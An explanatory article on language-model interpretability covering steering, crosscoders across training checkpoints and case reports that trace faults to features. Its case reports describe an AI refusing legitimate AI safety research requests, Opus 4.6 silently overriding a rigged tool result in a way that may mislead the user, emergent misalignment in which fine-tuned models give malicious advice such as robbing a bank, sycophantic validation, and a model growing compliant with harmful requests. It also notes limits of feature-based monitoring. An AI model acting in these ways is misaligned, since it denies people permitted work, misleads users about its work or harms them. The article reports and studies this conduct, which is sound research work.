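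To find a direction for each word the model might output, the researchers calculated how a small change to the activation vector at one layer would affect the last layer's vector, at the same token and at later ones. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts because an activation could lead to a word on one prompt for reasons peculiar to that prompt. They then combined the average with the weights that turn the last layer's vector into scores for each token, which gave one direction per token in the model's vocabulary at every layer. Only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at once, and together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations.

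Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answered 8, and "spider" appeared among the active directions although neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the answer changed to 6. Across 50 prompts with a hidden intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

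Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the answers directly, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model was still using the animal to work out the answer. If the "ant" direction had just contained some of the direction for "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

The team also made a separate representation of each intermediate concept by averaging activations, and split it into the part that these word directions could describe and the rest. The first part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the rest changed the answer on 28%. This fell to 6% when the researchers held the relevant word directions at their original values, so most of the effect of swapping the rest also passed through those directions.

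Other tasks did not depend on these directions. For passages in Spanish, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in these directions while the model read the question. The model then said that the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. They found the same division when the model counted characters to decide where to break a line. Changing the count in these directions from the forties to the sixties changed the number the model reported, but not where it broke the line.

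Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. His commentary appears alongside those of Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The method is limited to concepts that a single token can name. The Anthropic researchers do not claim that reading these directions is enough to monitor a model. A harmful behaviour that training had reinforced often enough might bypass these directions, as line breaking does.

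### Coffee, coffins and unstable steering

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt tested whether Anthropic's earlier results would hold for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, using public dictionaries with about 32,000 features for each of its 32 layers. The basic results did. A feature in layer 18 was active on words related to coffee in English, German and Japanese. With a steering coefficient of 2, it changed the completion of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. (The coefficient here multiplies the feature's direction, so it isn't comparable with the multiples of maximum activation in the Claude experiments.)

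A feature in layer 29 had the label "references to coffee" but was also active on "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". Steering therefore showed that the label was wrong and that the feature represented the letters "coff" rather than the drink. Similarly, a feature labelled "Morocco" was also active on "morsel" and "morals".

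Context also caused problems. A feature supposedly for drinks, particularly wine and coffee, was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active after "cup of" or "drank", including in "cup of poison". Three features in different layers had the same label, "references to coffee", but different inputs activated them and steering them changed the output in different ways.

In other tests, the amount of steering mattered in unexpected ways:

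- A tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a coefficient of 1, and to tennis only at 2.
- A feature for the effects of coffee on health produced coffee at 5. At 6 and 8 the model chose tea first, and at 8 its grammar began to break down.
- A feature for pigeons and airborne topics changed the example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin at 2, 5 and 10, and never to a pigeon.

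Steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to make the output chaotic, and in late layers it had little effect.

Ronge and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate problems, so the examples do not show how often steering fails. They also fixed the random seed and compared single continuations. If "baseball" and "soccer" were almost equally likely, a slight disturbance could have changed one to the other. Repeated samples, or the probability of each word, would show whether the tennis feature makes "soccer" more likely at low strength. But anyone using steering as a safety control would need to know how often it fails, and a few impressive successes don't show that either.

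They also criticise the usual test of side effects. An earlier Anthropic study of 29 features found that steering within a certain range did little harm to a model's score on a general knowledge benchmark. A feature that does nothing would pass this test. Ronge and colleagues suggest testing steering more like a drug, by measuring its intended effects and side effects across many conditions, even if nobody fully understands the mechanism.

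### What a successful intervention proves

A successful intervention shows that the altered activations influenced the output in that model, on the prompts tested and at the strength used. Joshi and colleagues note that, for refusal, it does not show that the change will work against new ways of tricking the model.

A successful intervention also doesn't show that the feature is the model's only or usual route to an answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, had a shortcut from Dallas to Austin as well as the route through Texas. A strong enough intervention may also make the model use a route that it rarely takes. To show that a route is the usual one, researchers would have to remove the feature when it is active at its normal strength, on a broad sample of ordinary prompts, and find that the behaviour usually disappears.

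The exact meaning of a feature can remain uncertain even after many successful interventions. Joshi and colleagues give the example of sentiment and topic. If every change in the data alters both, no analysis of that data can separate a feature for sentiment from one for topic. Researchers have to find or create cases in which only one of them changes. The funeral sentence separated the letters "coff" from the drink in this way, because it contained the letters but didn't mention coffee.

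Failed interventions are also ambiguous. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" did not change the model's continuation, yet the model must have represented the language somewhere to keep writing Spanish. For the same reason, if removing a deception feature did not change a model's behaviour, that would not show that the behaviour was honest.

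## Training records: how features form

Interventions show what a feature does in a finished model, but not why the model has it. Nobody specifies features such as one for plural nouns. They form through gradient descent, in which a program calculates how a small change to each weight would alter the model's loss on a batch of text, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The program repeats these two steps many thousands of times.

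Suppose a model has read "The teachers near the desk" and gives "are" a probability of 0.5. If "are" comes next, the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. A direction that marks plural subjects could raise the probability to 0.9 and cut the loss to 0.11. Gradient descent strengthens the weights that produce this direction because they lower the loss, even though the loss has no term for grammar.

The benefit of a feature also depends on how often it helps. A feature that reduces the loss by about 0.6 on one token in a thousand lowers the average loss by about 0.0006. If it helps on only one token in a million, the reduction is a thousandth of that. Networks should therefore learn common patterns first, and they generally do. Barez and colleagues report that networks learn simple statistics, such as which word tends to follow which, before more complex ones. Language models learn words mainly in order of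 frequency, whereas the order in which children learn them also depends on how concrete and how long the words are.

Researchers know much less about which statistics produce which representation, partly because they can't vary the structure of real text at will. *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026) instead uses artificial languages in which two levels of rules generate sequences of four tokens. When the rules were sparse, transformers learned the language in a single step, after a training time proportional to the square root of the vocabulary size.

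### Sudden jumps

The simplest observed case of features forming is in "Toy Models of Superposition", which measured what fraction of a dimension each feature had to itself. Five features arranged in a pentagon share two dimensions, so each has 2/5 of a dimension, while two opposite features share one, so each has 1/2. The experimenters tracked these fractions while training a model that ended up with all its features in opposite pairs. The fractions jumped between values, and some features swapped places. The loss dropped at the same moments, very slightly at the first jump and more at the second. The experimenters suspected that the smooth loss curves of large models consist of many small jumps like these.

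That is plausible, because abrupt gains at many different times can add up to a smooth curve. But Barez and colleagues cite a study showing the reverse, in which many attention heads improved gradually and their combined effect produced a sudden change. A jump in behaviour therefore does not imply that a single feature suddenly appeared.

The best-documented sudden change during language model training is the formation of induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. After "A B C A B", they look back to the first "A B" and predict C. In models that Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022, these heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, just as the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. To test whether the heads caused the improvement, which removing a head from a finished model could not show, Olsson and colleagues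 changed the architecture so that the mechanism could form within a single layer. One-layer models then gained an ability that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models gained it earlier.

### Matching features across checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved partway through training. Each of the Pythia research models has 154 public checkpoints, from step 0, when the weights are still random, to step 143,000. By then the model has processed 286 billion tokens, about 2 million per step.

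The features of two checkpoints are hard to compare because a concept's direction moves during training, so a probe or dictionary trained at one checkpoint works less well at another. Training a new dictionary at each checkpoint also makes comparison hard. Paulo and Belrose found that two dictionaries for the same model can share fewer than half of their entries.

A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for all the checkpoints together. Researchers run the same text through every checkpoint and save the activation vectors. If xₜ is the vector at checkpoint t, the crosscoder computes

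fᵢ = ReLU(Σₜ eᵢₜ·xₜ + bᵢ)

x′ₜ = cₜ + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢₜ

and training reduces

L = Σₜ ‖xₜ − x′ₜ‖² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢₜ‖

Each entry has one activation fᵢ at a given token, but a separate direction dᵢₜ for each checkpoint. The directions no longer have a fixed length. The penalty shrinks an entry's direction towards zero at any checkpoint whose vectors the entry doesn't help to rebuild, so the length indicates how strongly the feature is present there. For example, if an entry has an activation of 5 and its direction has a length of 0 at step 512, 0.2 at step 1,000 and 0.8 at step 10,000, its contributions to the three vectors have lengths of 0, 1 and 4. We would say that the feature began to form by step 1,000.

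In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested this interpretation of length by training linear probes at each checkpoint to predict from the activation vectors whether a feature was active. The probe's error tended to be lower when the feature's direction at that checkpoint was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87.

### From word endings to grammar

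In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used crosscoders to study how models learn to make verbs agree with their subjects. They studied Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM, three open models with about a billion parameters each. For each model, they tracked accuracy on pairs of sentences that differ only in the grammar being tested, and measured how similar middle-layer activations were between checkpoints. They then picked four checkpoints around the largest changes.

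| Model | Tokens processed at the chosen checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Pythia | 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion |
| OLMo | 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion |
| BLOOM | 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion |

Between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, Pythia's accuracy rose from near chance (50%) to above 90%, and then stayed level. The researchers trained crosscoders with 16,384 entries on two or three checkpoints at a time.

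To find out which features mattered for the task, the researchers estimated each feature's indirect effect, which is how much the score ln p(wrong) − ln p(right) would change if the feature were set to zero. If a model gives the correct answer "are" a probability of 0.9 and the wrong answer "is" 0.1, the score is −2.2. If removing a plural feature changed these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, the score would rise to −0.4, an effect of 1.8. The researchers approximated these effects from gradients instead of running the model again for every feature.

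They then defined the Relative Indirect Effect, which is the size of a feature's effect at one checkpoint divided by the sum of the effect's sizes at all the checkpoints compared. For example, effects of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30 at three checkpoints would give shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. These are some of the shares they found in Pythia.

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
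|---|---|---|---|
| The ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| "man", including in "manned" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Compound nouns, especially in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The early checkpoint relied more on particular words and endings, and the later ones more on grammatical categories. Most of the features that were important at 4 billion tokens still mattered at 286 billion, but many features mattered at only one of the two checkpoints, even though accuracy hardly changed. OLMo showed a similar trend, with more abstract features still emerging up to 3 trillion tokens. A flat test score is therefore poor evidence that a model still does the task the same way. An engineer who traces a fault to a feature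 at one checkpoint would have to check again after further training.

The shares don't show how large an effect is or whether it is positive or negative. A feature with a tiny effect at every checkpoint can still have a share of 0.99 at one of them, and a feature that first helped and later did harm can have the same shares as one that always helped. Bayazit and colleagues reduced the first problem by examining only the features with the largest effects. They also labelled features by hand and found early ones harder to interpret, which may affect how sharp the shift towards grammar looks.

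As BLOOM trained, shared features gradually replaced features for separate languages. After 6 billion tokens of training, the model had a feature for main verbs in English only, and its cross-language features mostly responded to punctuation. Later features responded to constructions in several languages, such as a verb followed by a particle. Languages written in Latin script shared the most features. Hindi still shared mostly low-level features with the other languages, such as those for punctuation, perhaps because Hindi verbs sometimes have to agree with the object as well as the subject.

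### When features appear

Ge and colleagues looked at far more of the training run, using 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They concentrated on the beginning by including all 20 checkpoints before step 10,000.

They found two main patterns. Some features existed in the random starting weights, dropped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens. That falls between the 1 and 4 billion tokens at which Bayazit and colleagues saw Pythia learn agreement. Once formed, most features lasted through the rest of training.

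Loss falls fastest before step 1,000, when few of these features exist. Ge and colleagues explain this by dividing training into a statistical phase and a feature phase. In the statistical phase, the model learns how often each token occurs and which tokens tend to follow it, and its loss approaches the lowest value this knowledge allows. To reduce loss further, the model has to represent more about the context. It does this in the feature phase, when features form in superposition. The timing supports this account, but the researchers did not test it by changing the training text.

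More complex features tended to appear later. Features that depend on the preceding token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and those that respond to repeated patterns between steps 10,000 and 100,000. But when Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 features, the correlation between its ratings and when the features peaked was only 0.31, so complexity accounted for about a tenth of the variation in peak time.

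Among the features the model uses for sentences like "The teachers near the desk are", those for plural nouns formed first. Two features that detect the end of the intervening phrase ("near the desk") formed later, one more accurate than the other. The most influential features changed during training. Removing a few dozen of them disrupted the model's performance, and keeping only those few dozen restored it.

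*The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) also reports thresholds in training time and in model size at which features for particular subjects emerge.

*Features have life history. And we should care* (Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues, 2026) claims that a small group of features forms early, lasts through most of training and is central to the model's predictions. The researchers trained separate sparse autoencoders at seven checkpoints of two small Pythia models. They matched features across checkpoints if their activations on the same 20,000 tokens had a correlation of at least 0.5. About 50 features in each model stayed matched through most of training. In the smaller model, 73% of these were present by step 1,000, when the model still predicted text badly. Removing all 51 lasting features from that model raised its loss by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for a similar number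 of broad but less lasting features and about zero for narrow ones.

The backbone is less informative than it sounds. Nineteen of the 51 features had vague labels or responded to things like broken characters and fragments of Chinese text. Removing only these 19 raised the loss by 0.91, while removing the 32 clearly labeled features had almost no effect. The uncertainty ranges for 0.90 and 0.57 also overlap, although the gap was clearer in the larger model.

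Stecher and colleagues also conclude that a feature's activation pattern settles before its direction does. This fits Ge and colleagues' finding that directions after step 1,000 were nearly at right angles to those before it and kept rotating slowly. But Stecher and colleagues selected the backbone features for having stable activation patterns, so part of the result follows from the selection. The movement of directions still matters for monitoring, because a detector that reads a fixed direction may get worse as training continues.

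The studies found fairly similar timing, but they all used models from the same family, so they can't show that other models follow the same schedule. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that training runs with different random seeds mostly develop in the same order, though a few differ substantially.

### What chat training adds

A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers turn it into an assistant, or chat model, by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data such as conversations. Researchers can train a crosscoder on the base model and the chat model together. If an entry's direction has zero length in the base model, this suggests, but does not prove, that fine-tuning created the feature.

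Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that this conclusion is often wrong. The usual sparsity penalty can make shared features look new in two ways.

- **Shrinkage.** In the "blue square" example, a penalty with λ = 1 reduced an activation from 5 to 4.5. In a crosscoder, the penalty takes the same amount from each model's share. If a concept has a strength of 5 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, the crosscoder records 4.5 and 0, and the concept seems to be missing from the base model.
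- **Decoupling.** The penalty is the same for one entry with a direction in both models as for two entries with a direction in one model each. The crosscoder may therefore split a shared concept into a "chat-only" entry and a "base-only" one. Minder and colleagues found such pairs pointing in exactly the same direction.

To detect these errors, the researchers found the multiple of each supposedly new entry's chat direction that best helped rebuild the base model's vectors, then divided it by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. In Gemma 2 2B, the standard crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only entries, and most failed this test.

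A different crosscoder, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations and doesn't penalise length, largely avoided both errors. Its chat-only features were also easier to interpret:

- One had an activation of 57 on the question "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?". It seems to respond to questions about the model itself.
- Another responded strongly to a user's statement of dislike for French people and not at all to a question about building a bomb. A separate feature responded to requests for harmful instructions.
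- A third responded when the user stated something false. This is a feature for the user's errors, so it wouldn't by itself reveal a falsehood that the model told.

About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the special tokens that separate the user's turns from the model's.

Minder and colleagues tested whether these features affect behaviour. They added features to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how close the resulting predictions came to the chat model's own. Over the first nine tokens of a reply, the more chat-specific half of the features closed 50% of the gap, compared with 6% for the other half. But over whole replies, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild closed slightly more of the gap than the part it did rebuild. The features therefore miss a lot of what fine-tuning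 changes.

Even the better crosscoder can't distinguish a feature that fine-tuning created from an existing one that now activates on different text. Earlier research suggests that fine-tuning mostly adjusts what a model already has, for example by strengthening features for a persona.

There is less evidence about how features form during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its outputs. Minder and colleagues saw similar false "new" features when they compared models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning and for medical knowledge. Barez and colleagues describe a method that predicts when a model will start to exploit flaws in its scoring, but it relies on measures such as how varied the outputs are and does not track individual features.

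### From a feature back to its data

If engineers knew when a faulty feature formed, they could return to an earlier checkpoint and look at what the model was learning at the time. But published checkpoints are so far apart that engineers would have too much text to search between them. Those that Ge and colleagues used were about 13,700 steps, or 27 billion tokens, apart in the later part of training.

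Other methods estimate the influence of individual training examples. TracIn, for example, calculates two gradients at each checkpoint, one for a training example and one for the output being investigated, and takes their dot product. A positive dot product means that a small training step on the example would also have lowered the loss on the output. The sum of the dot products over the checkpoints estimates the example's influence, and the individual dot products show when that influence was greatest. In principle, one could replace the loss on an output with the activation of a feature to estimate which examples strengthened that activation.

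The original mathematics of influence assumed that a model reaches an exact minimum of the loss. In practice models never do, so these estimates have to allow for the difference. A simpler method is to search the training text for passages that match the output word for word. This can find memorised text but can't explain an answer that combines many sources.

Some methods already use internal directions to select training data. Barez and colleagues describe one that finds the direction for a trait such as flattery, then uses it before fine-tuning to flag examples likely to induce the trait. Another uses sparse autoencoders to label tokens related to an unwanted capability, so that developers can exclude them when training a new model. Both methods predict how data will affect a model, but debugging requires explaining a feature that already exists. In one case, a model's replies in Russian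 were traced back to training data.

The strongest evidence that certain data caused a feature would come from retraining the model without that data. Researchers have done this for capabilities, though it takes a lot of compute. In one experiment, they filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The models did not acquire the targeted knowledge. The responsible data can be much harder to find when its content seems unrelated to what the model learned. In experiments on subliminal learning, a model picked up another model's hidden bias by training on number sequences the other model had produced.

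The checkpoint studies are even further from explaining deception. They mostly used simple tasks such as subject–verb agreement, partly because the Pythia models can't do much more, and their largest model had 6.9 billion parameters. Following a larger model more closely would also take a lot of memory and computation, since the amount a crosscoder uses grows in proportion to the number of checkpoints.

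## Case reports: tracing a model's faults to its features

Engineers can seldom watch a faulty feature form. They usually start with a finished model that has done something wrong and work backwards. Developers and independent groups have published several such investigations since 2025. A complete report would go through five steps:

1. Reproduce the fault and measure how often it occurs. If a model goes wrong in 20% of its replies, five good replies in a row will happen by luck about a third of the time.
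2. Find candidate features that might be responsible.
3. Change those features and see whether the fault appears or disappears.
4. Repair the model for ordinary use, for example by retraining it or correcting its training data.
5. Check that the repair works on new prompts and hasn't damaged anything else.

Most published cases stop at or before the third step. Each case also raises the question of whether the team needed to look inside the model, because reading its outputs or searching its training data usually takes less work.

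### Invented answers

Language models sometimes make up facts, which researchers call hallucination. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball". That is a sensible guess for a model that predicts text, because the name of a sport nearly always follows such a phrase. When they asked about Batkin in a chat, the model's reply was an apology that it could find no record of him.

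In the attribution graph for the apology, a group of sports features promoted naming a sport, while a stronger group, which the researchers labelled "can't answer", promoted the apology. Features that are active on almost any chat prompt strengthen the "can't answer" group, so declining seems to be the model's default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen that group further. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activated a "known answer" group, which suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball".

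The researchers tested this by activating the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, and the model named a seemingly random sport (in one case, chess). When they suppressed the same features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes produced words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

They then looked at a mistake that arose naturally. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, one of Lindsey's co-authors, it replied that it didn't know. Some of the "known answer" features were active on the Karpathy question, though more weakly than on the question about Jordan. It seems that the model recognised Karpathy's name and that this was enough to suppress the "can't answer" features, even though it could not name one of his papers. When the researchers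 suppressed the "known answer" features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

This case has a reproducible fault, candidate features and interventions in both directions. But the interventions had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activity, and activating the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. They did not attempt a repair. The obvious one, suppressing the "known answer" features, would probably do harm, because it also made the model unsure about Jordan. A usable repair would have to distinguish recognising a name from knowing the fact asked about.

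Someone without access to the model's activations could have asked it for papers by a hundred researchers of varying fame. If it made up answers mostly about the famous ones, that would have suggested that familiarity was the cause. This test would probably have taken less time than building an attribution graph, but it would not have shown that the model declines to answer by default and that familiar names suppress this default. Searching the training data seems less promising, because the false answer need not come from any particular false document.

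### Bad advice and the toxic persona

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect by fine-tuning the model on wrong advice in any one of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. The researchers scored each model by how often its answers to 44 prompts showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

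To find out what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features for a middle layer of GPT-4o. They ran the 44 prompts through the model before and after the bad fine-tuning, ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen, and took the top 1,000. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each feature and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of replies incoherent. Steering the misaligned models away from these ten features reduced their misalignment.

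The most powerful of the ten, which the researchers named the "toxic persona" feature, is active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training by having it play a character. Several of the others respond to sarcasm. The researchers suggest that the model learns many characters from its original training text, including villains and cynics. On this account, fine-tuning on bad advice can strengthen one of these characters, because that makes bad advice more likely and so lowers the loss, but it also brings out the rest of the character's behaviour.

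No single feature explains everything the misaligned models did. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. Fine-tuning on subtly wrong advice tended to activate a feature for understatement, while absurdly wrong advice activated features for sarcasm.

Wang and colleagues largely repaired the model they had trained on insecure code by training it for just 35 more steps, with four examples in each. Training on secure code lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%, which reflected one ambiguous reply, and training on correct health advice lowered it to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, though, some bad behaviours had not returned to normal after 180 steps, and the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code.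 Good examples from another subject seem to remove the general misalignment more thoroughly than the tendency to write insecure code.

However, this repair doesn't use the features. Anyone who knew that a model had learned from bad examples could have tried training it on good ones. OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, describes a repair that does use them. It examines features that became less active after the bad fine-tuning. The feature whose activity fell the most is normally strongest at the token that opens each of the assistant's replies. Restoring its activity by steering brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, with less than 1% of replies incoherent. This steering also makes answers clearer, more neutral and more practical, while steering the other way makes them more whimsical, so steering permanently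 toward the feature might narrow the model's range of styles.

The team did find the persona to some extent by reading outputs. They also used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for bad answers, and it sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning. But GPT-4o writes no such reasoning, and OpenAI warns that the reasoning of future models may be less informative. Searching the training data would not have helped much, since the researchers had put the bad examples there themselves. They didn't know why the effect spread so widely.

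The features were more useful as an early warning. When the team mixed good and bad examples, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active at 5% bad data, while the misalignment score on the 44 prompts was still zero. The score rose only at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

Wang and colleagues say this was a fairly easy audit. They already knew about the fault, could produce it without much sampling and could grade it automatically. The fine-tuning was also short and narrow, so the change they were looking for was probably one of the largest inside the model. Real post-training is longer and changes many things at once.

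Independent work supports the main findings. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared four open models before and after fine-tuning that made them misaligned. Features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation became more active, and features for safety and the assistant's identity became less active. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned models to nearly normal behavior. The team then searched a million web documents for the features' likely origin and found stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. These stories are a plausible origin, but showing that they created the features would require retraining a model without them.

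### Starting from the bad reply

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning requires two closely related models, which an engineer may not have. A feature's activity can also change a lot without causing the fault. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe a method that finds candidates using only the faulty model. They sample it repeatedly on the same prompts until they have pairs of replies, one bad and one good. For each feature, they then estimate how much less likely the model would have been to write a given reply if the feature's activation on the prompt had been at its average level:

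estimated rise in loss = −(slope of the loss) × (activation − average activation)

The slope is how much the loss on that reply changes for each extra unit of activation. Suppose a feature has an activation of 5 on the prompt and 1 on average. If each unit lowers the loss on the bad reply by 0.2, the estimate is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. If each unit raises the loss on the good reply by 0.1, the estimate for that reply is −0.4. The difference, 1.2, measures how much the feature shifted the model towards the bad reply over the good one. The researchers average these differences over all the pairs, then use steering to test the top 100 features. The estimate takes little enough compute to run on two million features, but it becomes inaccurate if the slope changes much between the two activation levels.

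They tried the new method on two models. One had become misaligned after training on false health information, and the other sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. They used 35 pairs of replies for the first model and 148 for the second. In both cases, the method found more features that could steer the behaviour than ranking features by their change in activity did.

The same feature ranked first for both faults. It is active on heated political argument, and the words it promotes include "outrage", "unacceptable" and "screaming". Steering well-behaved models with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. A careful reader might have noticed that both kinds of bad reply were excessive, but probably wouldn't have guessed that they had a common cause. Dupre la Tour and Mossing don't report a lasting repair, or a test of whether suppressing this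 feature would make a legitimate political speech worse.

### Replies in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* summarises one example, in which a distressed user wrote in English late at night and mentioned a glass of vodka, and the model replied in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns activation vectors into English descriptions. Their results suggest that the word "vodka" did not trigger the Russian reply. The descriptions mentioned Russian before the model had reached that word, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne.

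The team examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each, the descriptions named the language well before the model started writing in it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. They also suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a non-native English speaker. The team suspected that some training examples were faulty because someone had translated a foreign prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. A model trained on such examples would benefit from inferring the user's "real" language. The team later found training data of this kind.

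This is one of the few cases that traces an odd output through the model's activations to a likely cause in the training data. But the evidence from inside the model is observational. Changing the drink meant editing the prompt rather than the activations directly, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not report removing the bad examples and retraining the model.

The interpretability company Goodfire took that extra step with a different fault. During post-training, a small open model, OLMo 2 7B, had learned to comply with some harmful requests that it used to refuse. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes how Goodfire used probes to find the training examples responsible. Filtering out those examples and retraining tested both whether they had caused the behaviour and whether removing them would fix it. The behaviour was significantly reduced.

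I suspect a data search would have solved the Russian case about as quickly. A simple program can flag every training example whose prompt and reply are in different languages, and an engineer who saw the model answer English prompts in Russian would have good reason to run it. The search would also return ordinary translation requests, so the engineer would have to pick out the mistakes. The NLA helped mainly by suggesting what to look for.

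### A calculation that disagreed with the tool

Anthropic's automated tests also found that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored a tool's output when it was surprising. In one test, the user posed an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked the model to solve it by running code. The testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. Its instructions said that users could not see the tool's output, but also told it to report results accurately.

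The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and a feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's output. Both influenced the final answer, but the 91 features did so more strongly. The two methods agree, but an attribution graph only estimates influence, and the researchers do not report intervening on these features or repairing the fault.

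The model may have deceived its user. The number was correct, but the user would naturally assume that the tool had returned it. The NLA descriptions mentioned deception and an incorrect result only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch without planning to mislead anyone. That interpretation is reasonable, but it relies on the NLA not mentioning deception at earlier tokens, and nobody can check an NLA's claims about intentions.

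A reader could have explained most of the fault from the transcript alone. It showed that the tool returned 492 and the model answered 491, which is correct, so the model most likely did the sum itself. The main reason to look inside the model was to investigate its intent.

### Refusing to help with safety research

The same question came up when Claude models refused reasonable requests for help with AI safety research. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, the report published with the model in February 2026, gives the example of a user who wanted to make test prompts look more realistic, so that a model could not tell it was being tested. Opus 4.6 refused, saying among other things that this would undermine safety evaluations. The request was meant to improve them, so Anthropic wondered whether the model was giving a false excuse.

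Features for harmful, illegal and deceptive acts were active on the user's request, before the model began its reply. The researchers found no additional features for concealment or false excuses where the model gave its reasons. They concluded that it had mistaken the request for a harmful one. The early activation of the harm features supports this better than the absence of concealment features, because a dictionary may lack a feature for false excuses. The researchers didn't test whether suppressing the harm features would have prevented the refusal.

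Anthropic had already reached much the same explanation by reading outputs. The refusals were easy to avoid by rewording the request, and phrasing common in attempts at misuse, such as long justifications, seemed to trigger them. Opus 4.6 refused 14% of such requests, compared with around 60% for the Claude 4.5 models. The feature analysis was done on Opus 4.6 itself, so it can't account for that improvement.

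Another case in the system card shows why good outputs are not enough to confirm that a fault is fixed. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes referred to instructions to play down animal welfare, though nobody had given it any. The instructions came from a fictional scenario in a well-known 2024 experiment on Claude. The final model did this much less, although Anthropic had made no specific attempt to fix it. But when researchers used an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activation vectors, on a prompt where the final model's reply no longer mentioned the scenario, the oracle still described it. Oracles can invent details, so this result justifies further checks but doesn't prove that the association remained.

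### A fault that engineers traced from outputs

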